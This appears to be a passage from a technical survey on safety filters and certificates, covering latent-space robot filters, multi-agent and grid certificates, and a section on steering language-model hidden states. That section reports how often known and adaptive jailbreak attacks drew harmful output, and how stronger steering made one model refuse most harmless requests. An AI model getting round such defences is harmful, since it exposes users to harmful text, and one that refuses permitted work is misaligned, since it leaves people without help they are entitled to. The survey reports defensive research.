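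Demonstrations that break the constraint are a bigger problem. Scobee and Sastry's method never forbids anything that appears in a demonstration, so if a single driver crosses a forbidden cell, the method treats that cell as permitted. Labelling each run as a success or a failure helps, but it can mark safe states as unsafe, because a racing car that crashes at the last corner was safe for most of the lap. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (Cao, Joa and Borrelli, 2025) therefore removes a state from the unsafe examples if nearby states from successful runs surround it. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) accepts some potentially unsafe steps when avoiding them would make the agent too cautious to earn much reward.

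Experts may also hold back for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose the car's drivers always brake at 2 m/s² for their passengers' comfort, but the program models them as minimizing only time. It will infer p ≥ v²/4, just as it would if the brakes could not exceed 2 m/s². Yang and Sibai note that their method also becomes too cautious when experts depart from the reference controller while still safe.

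The opposite error occurs when the experts had no reason to break a constraint. In Scobee and Sastry's grid world, the true constraints included a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The agents were heading for the bottom right corner and would hardly ever have made that move, so the program never inferred the ban. The omission made no difference to the original task, but a robot that used the learned constraints to reach the top left corner would break the ban right away.

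## Can a safety filter work when the state is seen only through images or text?

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. The full state includes the position of every sweet and the shape of the bag, and nobody has equations for how they will move. The robot has only camera images, and a colour image of 128 × 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, far too many for reachability analysis on a grid. A *latent safety filter* compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers, called the *latent*, and applies reachability analysis to the latent instead. It can prevent failures that nobody could write down as a formula, but it can react only to information the latent contains.

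### Reachability inside a world model

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, build the filter in four steps:

1. Train a *world model* on recordings of the robot, including random movements and failures. Its encoder turns an image into a latent z, and its predictor estimates the next latent from the present one and the robot's action.
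2. Label recorded images as safe or failed, and train a classifier ℓ(z) to be positive for safe latents and negative for failed ones. This replaces the distance to the failure set.
3. Use reinforcement learning on trajectories predicted by the world model to learn a safety value function and a backup policy.
4. At run time, encode the current image and switch to the backup policy if the value is too low.

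The value function satisfies the discounted equation that Fisac and colleagues introduced in 2019, except that the equation now uses latents instead of states and averages over the possible next latents that the world model predicts. The robot doesn't have to spill any more sweets in step 3, because the spills happen only in the model's predictions. Long predictions drift away from anything in the recordings, so in a driving simulation the researchers started each predicted run from a recorded image and stopped it after 25 steps.

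On a real robot arm, the filter corrected a human operator's movements before they caused a spill, and it still worked when the colour of the bag and the background changed. Adding the filter to a policy trained by imitation reduced failures by 63.6%. Nakamura and colleagues point out that even an exact solution would assure safety only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) adapts the design to humanoid robots, using a world model that predicts the next three latents from the last three.

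### A constraint given as a picture

A classifier fixes the constraint during training, but *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user change it at run time by supplying an image of what the robot must avoid, such as sweets in one corner of a table. The margin ℓ is the negative of the similarity between the current latent and the latent of that image, and the state counts as a failure when the similarity exceeds a threshold. Before the comparison, a small network extracts the features that matter, such as object positions. Any recorded image can serve as the constraint during training, so one value function covers all these constraints.

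In a driving simulation, AnySafe's backup policy avoided failure from 92.4% of the starting states where that was possible, compared with 90.8% for a latent filter trained for one fixed constraint. A version given the car's exact position and heading reached 98.8%. Without the network that extracts features, the figure fell to 83.6%.

In a test with a real robot arm that swept chocolates across a table, three fixed filters each protected one region. AnySafe detected a new constraint between two of the regions, but none of the fixed filters did. However, AnySafe can adapt only to images like those in its world model's training data, and its similarity measure needs detailed labels. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) studies filters whose constraint depends on language instead of an image.

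### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

Switching to a backup policy often ends the task. A barrier function filter would make smaller corrections, but Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that value functions learned in a latent space work poorly in such a filter, for two reasons.

A barrier filter needs a value that falls gradually as the boundary gets closer, and a classifier may not provide one. For the car and the wall, a perfect classifier would give ℓ = 1 everywhere short of the wall and −1 beyond it. Without discounting, V would then be 1 in every state from which the car can stop, whether it has 1 m to spare or 100 m.

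The other reason is that the critic learns mostly from the cautious actions of the backup policy, which may never grasp the bag. As a result, it is poor at judging the actions a task policy would propose.

LatentCBF penalises the classifier when its slope between safe and failed examples departs from a chosen value, which requires no extra labels. It also takes half of the critic's training runs from a task policy. The researchers proved that a smooth margin ℓ guarantees a smooth value function V, provided that the dynamics don't magnify small differences too quickly. Under that condition, the steepest slope of V is at most a fixed multiple of the steepest slope of ℓ.

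At run time, the filter samples thousands of actions, keeps those that satisfy the barrier condition, and picks the one closest to the proposal. This takes about 10 ms for 7,600 samples. They tested it on the bag of sweets, with 20 trials from each of three starting positions:

| Filter | Spilled | Stopped without lifting the bag | Lifted safely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
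| Switching to a backup policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier filter, ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter turned every spill into a stalled attempt, so it completed no more tasks than the unfiltered policy. LatentCBF has no formal guarantee, but it doubled the completion rate by steering the arm to a safer grasp. Its stalled attempts all came from one starting position, where its corrections sometimes led the arm into situations the task policy had not learned to handle.

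### Dangers that the camera doesn't show

A single photograph of the car shows its distance from the wall but not its speed. At 30 m, a car moving at 10 m/s can stop with 20 m to spare, while one moving at 20 m/s will crash. If both cars have the same latent, any filter that uses only this latent and the proposed action must treat them alike, however well it is trained. It will either let the fast car crash or stop the slow one unnecessarily.

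*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrated the problem on a real robot arm. In one task, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax reached 72 °C. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials when it used both an ordinary camera and an infrared camera, but failed to lift it in 85% of trials with the ordinary camera alone.

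The researchers also measured how much each kind of image reduces uncertainty about whether the wax is too hot. On a scale where 1 means no uncertainty remains, ordinary images scored 0.22 and infrared images 0.80.

They then trained a world model to reconstruct both ordinary and infrared images from ordinary images alone. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera at run time. The ordinary images still showed little about the temperature, so the filter intervened earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures. The model seems to have learned from the extra training that lifting the pan cools the wax, which is enough for the filter to choose the right action but not to time it well.

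In another task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera can't show whether the bottle contains rice until the rice spills. For over half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model had put the probability of failure below 20%. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once in 50 trials.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

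*Conformal calibration* can compensate for such overconfidence by adjusting the filter's threshold. Suppose the filter gives each action a danger score and blocks any action that scores τ or higher. To keep the chance of accepting an unsafe action at or below ε, the designer collects n unsafe actions that were not used in training and sets τ to the k-th smallest of their scores, where k is ε(n + 1) rounded down.

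With 99 unsafe actions and ε = 5%, τ is the fifth smallest score. If a new unsafe action comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The filter accepts the action only if its score is below τ, which means it ranks among the five lowest. The probability of this is at most 5%, even if the scores are poor.

Kim and colleagues applied this calibration to the rice, with 50 recorded spills and a target of 12%. The camera-only filter then had to refuse any movement with a predicted failure probability of 2% or more, while the filter that also used touch had to refuse only at 24% or more. Calibration made the two filters equally safe. With a full bottle, both let the arm pour in 14% of trials, close to the target. With an empty bottle, the camera-only filter refused more harmless pours because it had less information. It allowed 18%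 of them, compared with 60% for the filter with touch.

The bound holds on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a worse filter. It may also fail if the robot meets situations unlike those in the calibration data. Kim and colleagues calibrated on whole trajectories, but a bound calibrated on single actions applies to each action separately, so the risk adds up over a long run.

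Other methods respond to errors in the world model. In *When World Models Lie* (2026), John Cao and Somil Bansal compare each prediction with what the robot then observes. When the errors grow, their filter considers a wider range of latents and uses the lowest safety value among them. The filter in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) also intervenes when the world model is too uncertain about the result of an action.

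### How much caution a latent forces

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how many safe actions a filter has to refuse because of its latent. They group recorded actions into *cells*, so that each cell contains similar actions taken at similar latents. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. For example, suppose the recordings fall into three cells:

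| Cell | Safe actions | Unsafe actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 20 | 8 |

To refuse all ten unsafe actions, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse everything in B and C. That includes 50 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 50%. The same counting argument works for any number of cells. The overlap is the smallest share of safe actions that a cell-by-cell filter can refuse if it refuses every recorded unsafe action. A better encoder might place the two unsafe actions from B in C instead, which would reduce the overlap to 20%.

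The minimum applies only to filters that refuse every unsafe action. With the original encoder, a filter that could accept two of the ten unsafe actions could allow everything in B and refuse only 20% of the safe actions. The overlap also depends on cell size, and would be zero if every recorded action had its own cell. A trained classifier can make different decisions within a cell, so it may refuse fewer safe actions than the overlap.

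Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three designs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushed a ball toward a goal. A block at a random position was visible only in the camera images. The first design trained a classifier on the latent of an unchanged world model, the second added the safety labels to the world model's own training, and the third trained a separate encoder on the safety labels alone. All three filters used conformal calibration at 2%.

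| | Unchanged world model | Labels added to its training | Separate encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted when the block was the danger | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The unchanged world model received images of the block, but its latent omitted the block. Mootz and colleagues confirmed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the unchanged world model distinguished none of the pairs. Adding labels to the model's training raised the share distinguished to 10%, and the separate encoder reached 86%.

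This weakness did not show in the conformal bound because the bound covers all unsafe actions together. A filter that rarely misses collisions with walls can meet the 2% target and still miss many collisions with the block.

The planner also reached 72% of the reachable goals without a filter, but 48% of all its runs ended in a collision. The separate encoder cut this to 7% without reaching fewer goals. The other two filters had even fewer collisions, at 4% and 1%, but they often stopped the ball before it made any progress. These results come from one maze and one world model. The calibration also used random actions, so the 2% bound doesn't strictly cover the actions the planner proposed.

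### Steering the hidden states of a language model

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, every layer of the network produces a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers that also reflects the preceding text. Several groups treat this hidden state as the state of a control system, where the action is a small change to the hidden state and the failure set is the set of hidden states associated with harmful text.

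In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) define the margin ℓ as 0.5 minus a classifier's probability that the text is offensive. They train a network to predict the smallest margin over the rest of the response. If this predicted value is too low, their method, BRT-Align, tries small random changes to the hidden state and applies the one with the highest value. A negative value means that the response is heading for offensive text if nobody intervenes, whereas in a true backward reachable tube no action could prevent it.

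On Llama2-7b, an open model from Meta, the monitor flagged 98.5% of the offensive responses, but also 25% of the harmless ones. If 14% of responses are offensive, as they were for this model on one benchmark, about three in five alarms would be false.

Karnik and Bansal also tested steering on five models, using prompts that had led to offensive responses. Between 54% and 85% of the responses became inoffensive, depending on the model. The same classifier supplied the training signal and scored the results, so the test doesn't show whether the responses would count as inoffensive by another measure. Steering made the text less coherent, and one response digressed about a snowstorm.

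Xin Chen, Yarden As and Andreas Krause proposed a geometric approach called SaP in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025). SaP learns several flat boundaries from labelled examples and uses the region inside all of them, a polytope, as the safe set. If a hidden state falls outside, SaP searches for a nearby point inside.

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, replace the flat boundaries with curved ones and the search with a formula. They train neural networks b_k to be positive on hidden states from harmless responses and to have at least one negative value on those from harmful responses. Every token of a harmful response counts as unsafe, even if that word is innocent. The action u is the change in the hidden state from one token to the next. The filter picks the u closest to the model's own change that satisfies the barrier condition ∇B · u + αB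 ≥ 0, where B combines all the networks:

B = −(1/κ) ln Σ e^(−κ b_k).

B is a smooth function that never exceeds the smallest b_k. For example, when κ = 10 and two networks output 0.5 and 0.1, B is 0.098. Each correction took 2.4 ms, compared with 191 ms for SaP.

The table gives the percentage of attempts that drew a harmful response from the model. The known attacks are nine methods that also supplied training data, but with different harmful requests. Tran and colleagues excluded the adaptive attack, which adjusts to the defence, from training.

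| Model | Known attacks: no defence / SaP / BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack: no defence / SaP / BarrierSteer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 / 8.0 / 0.0 | 70 / 67 / 53 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 / 23.9 / 0.8 | 74 / 70 / 20 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 / 6.9 / 1.3 | 72 / 76 / 2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 / 5.4 / 0.7 | 62 / 63 / 25 |

BarrierSteer stopped nearly all known attacks, but the adaptive attack still succeeded about half the time on Gemma. On Qwen2-1.5B, strengthening the correction by raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success from 25% to 3%, but the model then refused 77% of harmless requests, up from 29%, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 56% to 38%. Even with α at 0.01, its score on a mathematics test was 13%, down from 25% without steering.

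It is unclear how much the curved boundaries matter. In a test with 14 categories of harm, Tran and colleagues got harmful responses to 22.8% of prompts without steering, 2.9% with flat boundaries and 0.9% with curved ones. But *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), which uses a different set of features, found that its learned boundaries converged to two flat planes.

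The barrier condition constrains the hidden state, not the text, and holds only under a local approximation of how that state changes. Tran and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on the learned functions capturing the intended meaning of safety.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, instead define failure by what happens in the world. They study *agents*, language models that act on a user's behalf, for example by shopping or driving. The state summarizes what the agent has read and done, the action is its text output, such as "steer left", and the failure set might contain collisions or bank balances below the user's living costs. Most safeguards for language models block dangerous outputs, but an agent that refuses to steer as a car approaches an obstacle can cause a crash. Pandya and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning to train both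 a safety value function and a backup policy that supplies a safer output. In simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance, the resulting filter predicted failures more accurately than safeguards trained on text labels, without making the agents worse at their tasks. The same filter can protect different language models because it needs no access to their weights.

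## How can a certificate cover a network with thousands of parts?

The filters described so far each protect one system, or a few that share a small state. An electricity grid or a fleet of cars can have thousands of coupled parts, and a single certificate for all of them quickly becomes too large to compute. If a network has a thousand parts with three state variables each, a quadratic certificate for all 3,000 variables has about 4.5 million coefficients, and a polynomial of degree four has about 3.4 trillion. A separate quadratic for each part has six coefficients, or 6,000 across the network. A single filter would also need measurements from every part at every step, and engineers would have to redo the proof whenever a part joined.

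Researchers therefore certify the parts and then prove that the results combine, since safe parts can still make an unsafe network.

### Contracts between neighbours

An *assume-guarantee contract* states how a part will behave as long as its neighbours stay within given bounds. Suppose two adjoining rooms each have a heater, and a room fails if its temperature is more than 2.5 °C from its target. Draughts can push a room up to 1 °C off target, and half of the neighbouring room's deviation comes through the wall. If room 2 stays within b₂ degrees of its target, room 1's heater can keep room 1 within 1 + 0.5b₂ degrees of its target. The same holds with the rooms swapped.

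A bound of 2 °C works for both rooms because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. If the bound were 1.5 °C, a room whose neighbour stayed within it would only be guaranteed to stay within 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75 °C, which is too loose.

Each room's guarantee depends on the other's, so the proof must rule out both rooms leaving their bounds together. It does this one time step at a time. For each room, the engineer computes a controlled-invariant set, where the heater can keep the room whatever the neighbour does within its bound. If both rooms are in their sets now, both bounds hold now, so both heaters can keep their rooms in the sets at the next step. Rooms that start in these sets therefore stay there forever.

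Chen, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Safety-Critical Control Synthesis for Network Systems*, proved this for any number of parts. Let λᵢ be the largest output that part i can produce inside its set, given its neighbours' bounds. If

λᵢ(neighbours' bounds) ≤ bᵢ for every part i,

then the sets of all the parts together form a controlled-invariant set for the network. A barrier function filter at each part can then enforce its own set.

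One part may amplify its neighbour's deviations if the neighbour sufficiently dampens the deviations it receives in return. Suppose 1.2 times room 2's deviation reaches room 1, and half of room 1's deviation reaches room 2. The smallest valid bounds are then 5.5 °C and 3.75 °C, since 1 + 1.2 × 3.75 = 5.5 and 1 + 0.5 × 5.5 = 3.75. Finite bounds exist here only if the product of the two gains, 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, is below one. Control engineers call this the *small-gain* condition. These bounds don't prove that the rooms are safe, because both exceed 2.5 °C.

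For real systems λᵢ rarely has a formula, so Chen and colleagues sample it. They try different bounds for a part's neighbours, compute a controlled-invariant set for each combination, and record the largest output. They then use an optimisation program to search for the smallest bounds that satisfy every contract. With ten values per neighbour, a part with two neighbours needs 100 computations and a part with six needs a million. If the neighbours' effects add up, as power flows into a grid node do, only their total matters. The number of computations per part then no longer grows with the number of neighbours, and the total work grows in proportion to the number of parts.

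In a test on a simulated grid with nine nodes, the filters kept the frequency within its limit. But the contracts fit only one layout of the network. After a line fails, the old bounds may be impossible to keep, and a separate controller has to plan a safe move to a new operating point. Contracts can also be too cautious, because they allow for every neighbour being at its worst value at once.

### Adding up certificates

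Another approach gives each part a *sub-barrier certificate* Bᵢ and adds these up to get a certificate for the network. Low values are safe here, as with the barrier certificates of the 2000s and unlike h and V. Each Bᵢ must satisfy

dBᵢ/dt ≤ −εᵢBᵢ + ρᵢ‖wᵢ‖²,

where wᵢ contains the states of the neighbours that affect part i. The part's own controller makes Bᵢ decay at the rate εᵢ, while its neighbours can push it up with a strength of ρᵢ. Bᵢ must also be at least φᵢ‖xᵢ‖², so a neighbour with a low certificate value has a small state and can't push hard.

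When we add the inequalities, part j lowers the total by εⱼBⱼ and raises it by at most (ρᵢ/φⱼ)Bⱼ for each part i it affects. If every part lowers the total by more than it raises it, the total falls. This is a small-gain condition for the whole network, and it is harder to meet when each part affects many others.

Akbarzadeh, Samari and colleagues (2025), in *From Formal Methods to Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Unknown Large-Scale Networks*, find these certificates, and the controllers that go with them, without a model of the parts. They record one trajectory of each part and use sum-of-squares programs to find a quadratic Bᵢ that is valid for every model consistent with the data. The guarantee is certain rather than probabilistic, but it has several requirements:

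- The dynamics must be polynomial, with a known maximum degree.
- The strengths of the connections between parts must be known.
- The measured rates of change may be noisy, but the noise must have a known bound.
- The trajectory must be varied enough to tell the possible terms of the model apart. Three state variables have nine possible terms up to degree two, which takes at least ten samples.

The tests covered seven networks of 1,000 to 2,000 identical parts, including chaotic Lorenz systems, spacecraft and oscillators. The parts were connected in lines, rings, stars, trees or all to all. Each part needed only 11 to 20 samples and about 4 to 10 seconds of computing on a laptop. An eighth network combined 900 parts of three kinds. However, the couplings were often very weak. In the fully connected Lorenz network, one part's state was multiplied by 0.00002 in another's equations, compared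 with 0.01 in the ring and factors of up to 28 inside each part.

The theorem also doesn't rule out the failure of a single part, because it defines network failure as all the parts being in their failure sets at once. Suppose two parts each start with Bᵢ at or below 10 and fail at 12 or above. The total starts at 20 or less, and if both fail it is at least 24, so a falling total rules out a joint failure. But the total could be 18 with one part at 15, where it has failed, and the other at 3.

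We can close this gap by tracking the largest Bᵢ instead of the total. Suppose a network has two parts, ε is 1, and each part pushes the other with a strength ρ/φ of 0.4. If both values start at or below 10 and one reaches 10, that value changes at a rate of at most −10 + 0.4 × 10 = −6, so neither can exceed 10. This argument requires each part's decay to outweigh the pushes it receives, rather than the pushes it causes. In the seven networks of identical parts, the condition that Akbarzadeh and colleagues checked is at least as strict, so it also rules out the failure of any single part.

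### Networks without a fixed size

Cars join and leave a road all the time, so a proof for exactly 2,000 cars has limited use. Researchers model such systems as infinite networks, but results for finite networks don't always carry over. For example, if the first part of a chain settles at 1 and each later part settles at twice the value of the one before, the tenth part settles at 512. Every finite chain has a largest value, but no single bound holds for chains of all lengths.

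Zaker, Nejati and Lavaei (2025), in *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies*, certify infinite networks without knowing the dynamics or which parts are connected. Their *storage certificates* satisfy

Bᵢ(next state) ≤ λᵢBᵢ(state) + sᵢ + cᵢ,

where λᵢ is a number below one and cᵢ is a constant. The *supply rate* sᵢ depends on the part's state and on its neighbours' influence. It resembles the energy that flows into a part from outside. In a *dissipative* network, these flows add up to zero or less, so the total can't build up. Checking this normally requires knowing the connections, but Zaker and colleagues instead use data to find an upper limit on each sᵢ.

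The data must cover the whole range of a part's states and of its neighbours' influence, with no large gaps. For points between samples, the program uses a limit on how fast the functions can change, which it also estimates from data. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe one part and its inputs, but not with the size of the network.

One test used a building with infinitely many identical rooms. Each room starts at 10 to 11 °C and fails at 12 °C or above. The program used 12,000 pairs of consecutive measurements, which put every possible combination of inputs within 0.0071 of a sample. The certificate's value is at most 150 in starting states and at least 200 in failed states. From the reported numbers, a room's next value is at most 116.2 plus 0.1 times its current value. A room with a value of 150 therefore drops to 131.2 or less at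 the next step, whatever its neighbours do within the sampled range.

Each of these rooms is safe on its own, so the connections don't matter. A network whose parts depend on their neighbours to stay safe would fail this test. When the parts differ, the theorem lets some make up for others in a weighted total, but then it guarantees little about any single part. For example, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the thirtieth part has about a billionth of the total weight.

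### Checking only the corners

In a *monotone system*, raising any state variable or input never lowers any state variable later. In a standard model of a freeway, for example, adding cars to one stretch never leads to fewer cars anywhere later. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses this property to certify networks with thousands of state variables.

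One example is a road with two segments and a constant inflow of cars. Both segments start with a density of at most 10, and the road fails if either density exceeds 40. If we run the simulator for one step from densities of 18 and 18.5, the model's equations give 17.98 and 18.46. Any state with lower densities must end up at or below these values, so every state in the box from (0, 0) to (18, 18.5) stays in the box. The box contains all the starting states and no failure states, so this one simulator query covers infinitely many states and proves that the road stays safe forever.

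This query worked because someone picked a good corner. To search for a proof automatically, Alavi and colleagues train a neural network B whose output can never fall when one of its inputs rises. They divide the state space into boxes and choose a threshold δ. The program then makes three checks:

1. B is at most δ at the top corner of every box of starting states.
2. B is above δ, by a margin, at the bottom corner of every box that covers part of the failure set.
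3. In every other box, if B is at most δ at the bottom corner, it is also at most δ at the state that follows the top corner.

The third check covers every state x in the box with B(x) ≤ δ. The bottom corner is no higher than x, so B is at most δ there too, and the check applies. The state that follows x is no higher than the one that follows the top corner, so B stays at or below δ. If the system has disturbances, the program also divides their range into boxes and uses the corners of those boxes.

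Training minimises the total violation of these checks. When the total reaches zero, the network is a proved certificate and needs no separate verifier such as α,β-CROWN. Alavi and colleagues also proved that if a monotone system is safe and its failure set has the right shape, a monotone certificate exists, so requiring B to be monotone excludes no such system in principle.

The program can also require B to be at or below δ at the next step only when it has been at or below δ for K steps in a row, instead of just one. Larger values of K allow much coarser boxes. On the two-segment road, four boxes were enough with K = 100, and training took 0.05 seconds. With K = 1, the program kept splitting boxes until it had 103,000. The hand-picked corner shows that the road doesn't need that many, but the program has no information about where a useful corner lies when it splits boxes.

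The table shows the larger benchmarks. Times are averages over ten runs on a laptop.

| System | State variables | K | Samples | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeway | 1,000 | 50,000 | 151,001 | 542 s |
| Oscillators, all connected | 9,000 | 2 | 9,007 | 396 s |
| Oscillators, 118-node grid layout | 118 | 2 | 125 | 10 s |
| Oscillators, 2,383-node grid layout | 2,383 | 2 | 2,390 | 30 s |
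| Oscillators, 13,659-node grid layout | 13,659 | 2 | 13,666 | 787 s |
| Interacting populations | 2,000 | 100 | 2,301 | 62 s |
| Ribosomes moving along RNA | 500 | 2,500 | 8,001 | 3,712 s |
| Ribosomes moving along RNA | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16,001 | 14,113 s |

Two earlier methods failed on every system in this table that Alavi and colleagues tested them on. Fossil 2.0, which trains a certificate on counterexamples, did not converge within 12 hours. The other method, which samples densely and limits how fast the functions can change, ran out of memory. Both succeeded on the population model with only two variables, in 48 and 86 seconds, while the new method took 5 seconds and nine samples. With three variables, neither earlier method converged.

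Neither of them uses monotonicity, so the comparison mainly shows how much monotonicity helps. The design of the neural network also mattered. Two older kinds of monotone neural network, trained in the same way, failed to certify the freeway or the 2,000-variable population model within 12 hours.

### How far the monotone result reaches

Alavi and colleagues proved that the number of simulator queries grows at most linearly with the number of state variables, n, if the number of boxes doesn't depend on n. Their benchmarks don't meet this condition. The freeway fails if any segment is too full, and this failure set needs at least one box per segment because a box that covered failures in two segments would have the empty road, a safe starting state, as its bottom corner.

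The sample counts still grew linearly, because checking a failure box takes one evaluation of B and no simulation. Every count in the table equals n + 3K + 1. But K may also have to grow with the network, as it did when the ribosome model doubled in size. Each query simulates the whole network, and the computing time for that model nearly quadrupled.

The benchmarks test size more than difficulty. If all 1,000 freeway segments start at a density of 10 and the inflow is at its maximum, one step later the first segment is at 9.97 and the others are still at 10. As on the two-segment road, this single query proves that no density ever exceeds 10, far below the limit of 40. The oscillator networks are safe even without a controller. Each oscillator's phase moves toward those of its neighbours, so the highest phase can never rise when all inputs are zero. These results don't show whether training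 would succeed on a network that operates close to its limits. If training doesn't reach zero violation, the program reports a failure, whether or not the system is safe.

The oscillator model is also much simpler than a working grid, even when it uses a real grid's layout. Each node has one variable, its phase angle, and its own control input. All of a node's connections have the same strength, and the model leaves out voltages, inertia and protective equipment. Adding inertia alone would break monotonicity, because a generator with inertia swings like a pendulum, so raising its angle lowers its speed a moment later.

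The failure set must be *upper-closed*, meaning that raising any variable of a failed state never makes it safe. Failures caused by too much of something, such as traffic density or the concentration of a drug, fit this condition. An obstacle in the middle of a room doesn't, because a robot can pass it on either side. A band, such as the permitted range of grid frequencies, isn't covered directly, but if the controller is already fixed, engineers can use two certificates, one for the upper limit and one, with all signs reversed, for the lower.

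When the program also learns a controller, the proof requires that controller to be monotone, so it must never reduce an input as the state rises. A ramp meter that admits fewer cars as the freeway fills would break this rule.

Engineers also have to know in advance that the system is monotone, because no finite number of queries can establish it. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. The usual embedding tracks an upper and a lower limit for each variable, which doubles the number of variables. These limits form a box that can grow with every step, as in forward reachability.

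### One certificate for every agent

In a fleet of identical drones or cars, one neural network can serve as the barrier function for every vehicle. Its input is the states of one vehicle and its neighbours. Engineers use a *graph neural network* because it accepts a varying number of neighbours in any order. In 2024, Songyuan Zhang, Oswin So and colleagues introduced GCBF+, which trains such a barrier function together with a control policy that all the vehicles share.

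Such a certificate can cover groups of any size because the condition is local. Suppose each agent responds to at most five others, and the barrier condition holds for every arrangement of an agent and up to five neighbours. An agent in a group of a thousand is always in one of these arrangements, so the proof applies to it. GCBF+ includes a theorem of this type, which holds if the barrier function is valid.

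However, training checks the condition only at sampled arrangements, and a larger group may produce arrangements that are rare in a small one, such as an agent hemmed in on all sides. GCBF+ had low reported collision rates in simulations with up to 1,024 agents, but the theorem does not guarantee those rates. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) notes that this earlier approach lacks formal verification.

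Zhou and colleagues give each agent i its own barrier value hᵢ, which must satisfy

dhᵢ/dt ≥ Σⱼ μᵢⱼhⱼ,

where the sum runs over the agent itself and its current neighbours. The weight on the agent's own value can be negative, but the weights on its neighbours' values can't. If hᵢ reaches zero while every other value is at or above zero, the agent's own term vanishes and the rest of the sum is zero or more. So hᵢ can't fall any further. Zhou and colleagues proved that if every agent's controller satisfies this condition, all the values stay at or above zero. This rules out the failure of any single agent, unlike a bound on a total. A second set of functions proves that the agents also reach their goals.

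To obtain such functions, the researchers start with a controller trained by reinforcement learning or by imitating an existing controller. A verification program searches for states that break the conditions, allowing for errors in the model of the dynamics, and training then continues on these counterexamples. They demonstrated the method in simulations of robot teams and of *platoons*, lines of cars that follow one another closely.

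A certificate for a small system can also transfer to a larger one with the same local structure. In a platoon where each car responds only to the one ahead, car 50 is in the same kind of situation as car 3. If the verification covered every state of a car and the one ahead, including every speed and gap that a longer platoon can produce, the proof extends to a hundred cars. If the small platoon only passed tests, the results are evidence about the larger one but not proof.

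The amount of computation needed for verification then depends on the size of a neighbourhood instead of the size of the fleet. A car and the one ahead, with two variables each, make a four-variable problem, which is easy to verify. A drone and its five neighbours, with six variables each, make a 36-variable problem. If a proof had to divide each axis into 16 pieces, it would need about 2 × 10⁴³ boxes, so even one crowded neighbourhood can be too large to verify.

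## What have these methods achieved on electricity grids?

Studies of electricity grids usually use more realistic equations than the 13,659-oscillator network in the previous section, but far fewer components. The largest grid model in the studies below has 200 *buses*, the junctions where lines, generators and loads connect. All of the studies tested their methods in simulation, and most enforce only one or two of the limits that a real grid must stay within.

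### What a grid has to withstand

Current heats a power line, which makes it expand and sag. This takes minutes, so an operator has some time to react. If nobody does, protective equipment disconnects the line, and its current shifts to other lines, which may also overload. Voltage has to stay within a band at every bus. It can drift over minutes or, near power electronics, change within milliseconds.

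A grid's frequency, 50 or 60 Hz depending on the country, shows whether supply matches demand. When demand exceeds supply, generators make up the difference from the energy of their rotation, so within seconds they slow down and the frequency falls. Operators generally keep the frequency within a tenth of a hertz of its target, according to *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems* (Tabas and Zhang, 2021).

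The generators also have to turn in step with one another. The *swing equation* is the standard model of this:

M dω/dt = P − Dω − Σ a_j sin(δ − δ_j),  with dδ/dt = ω.

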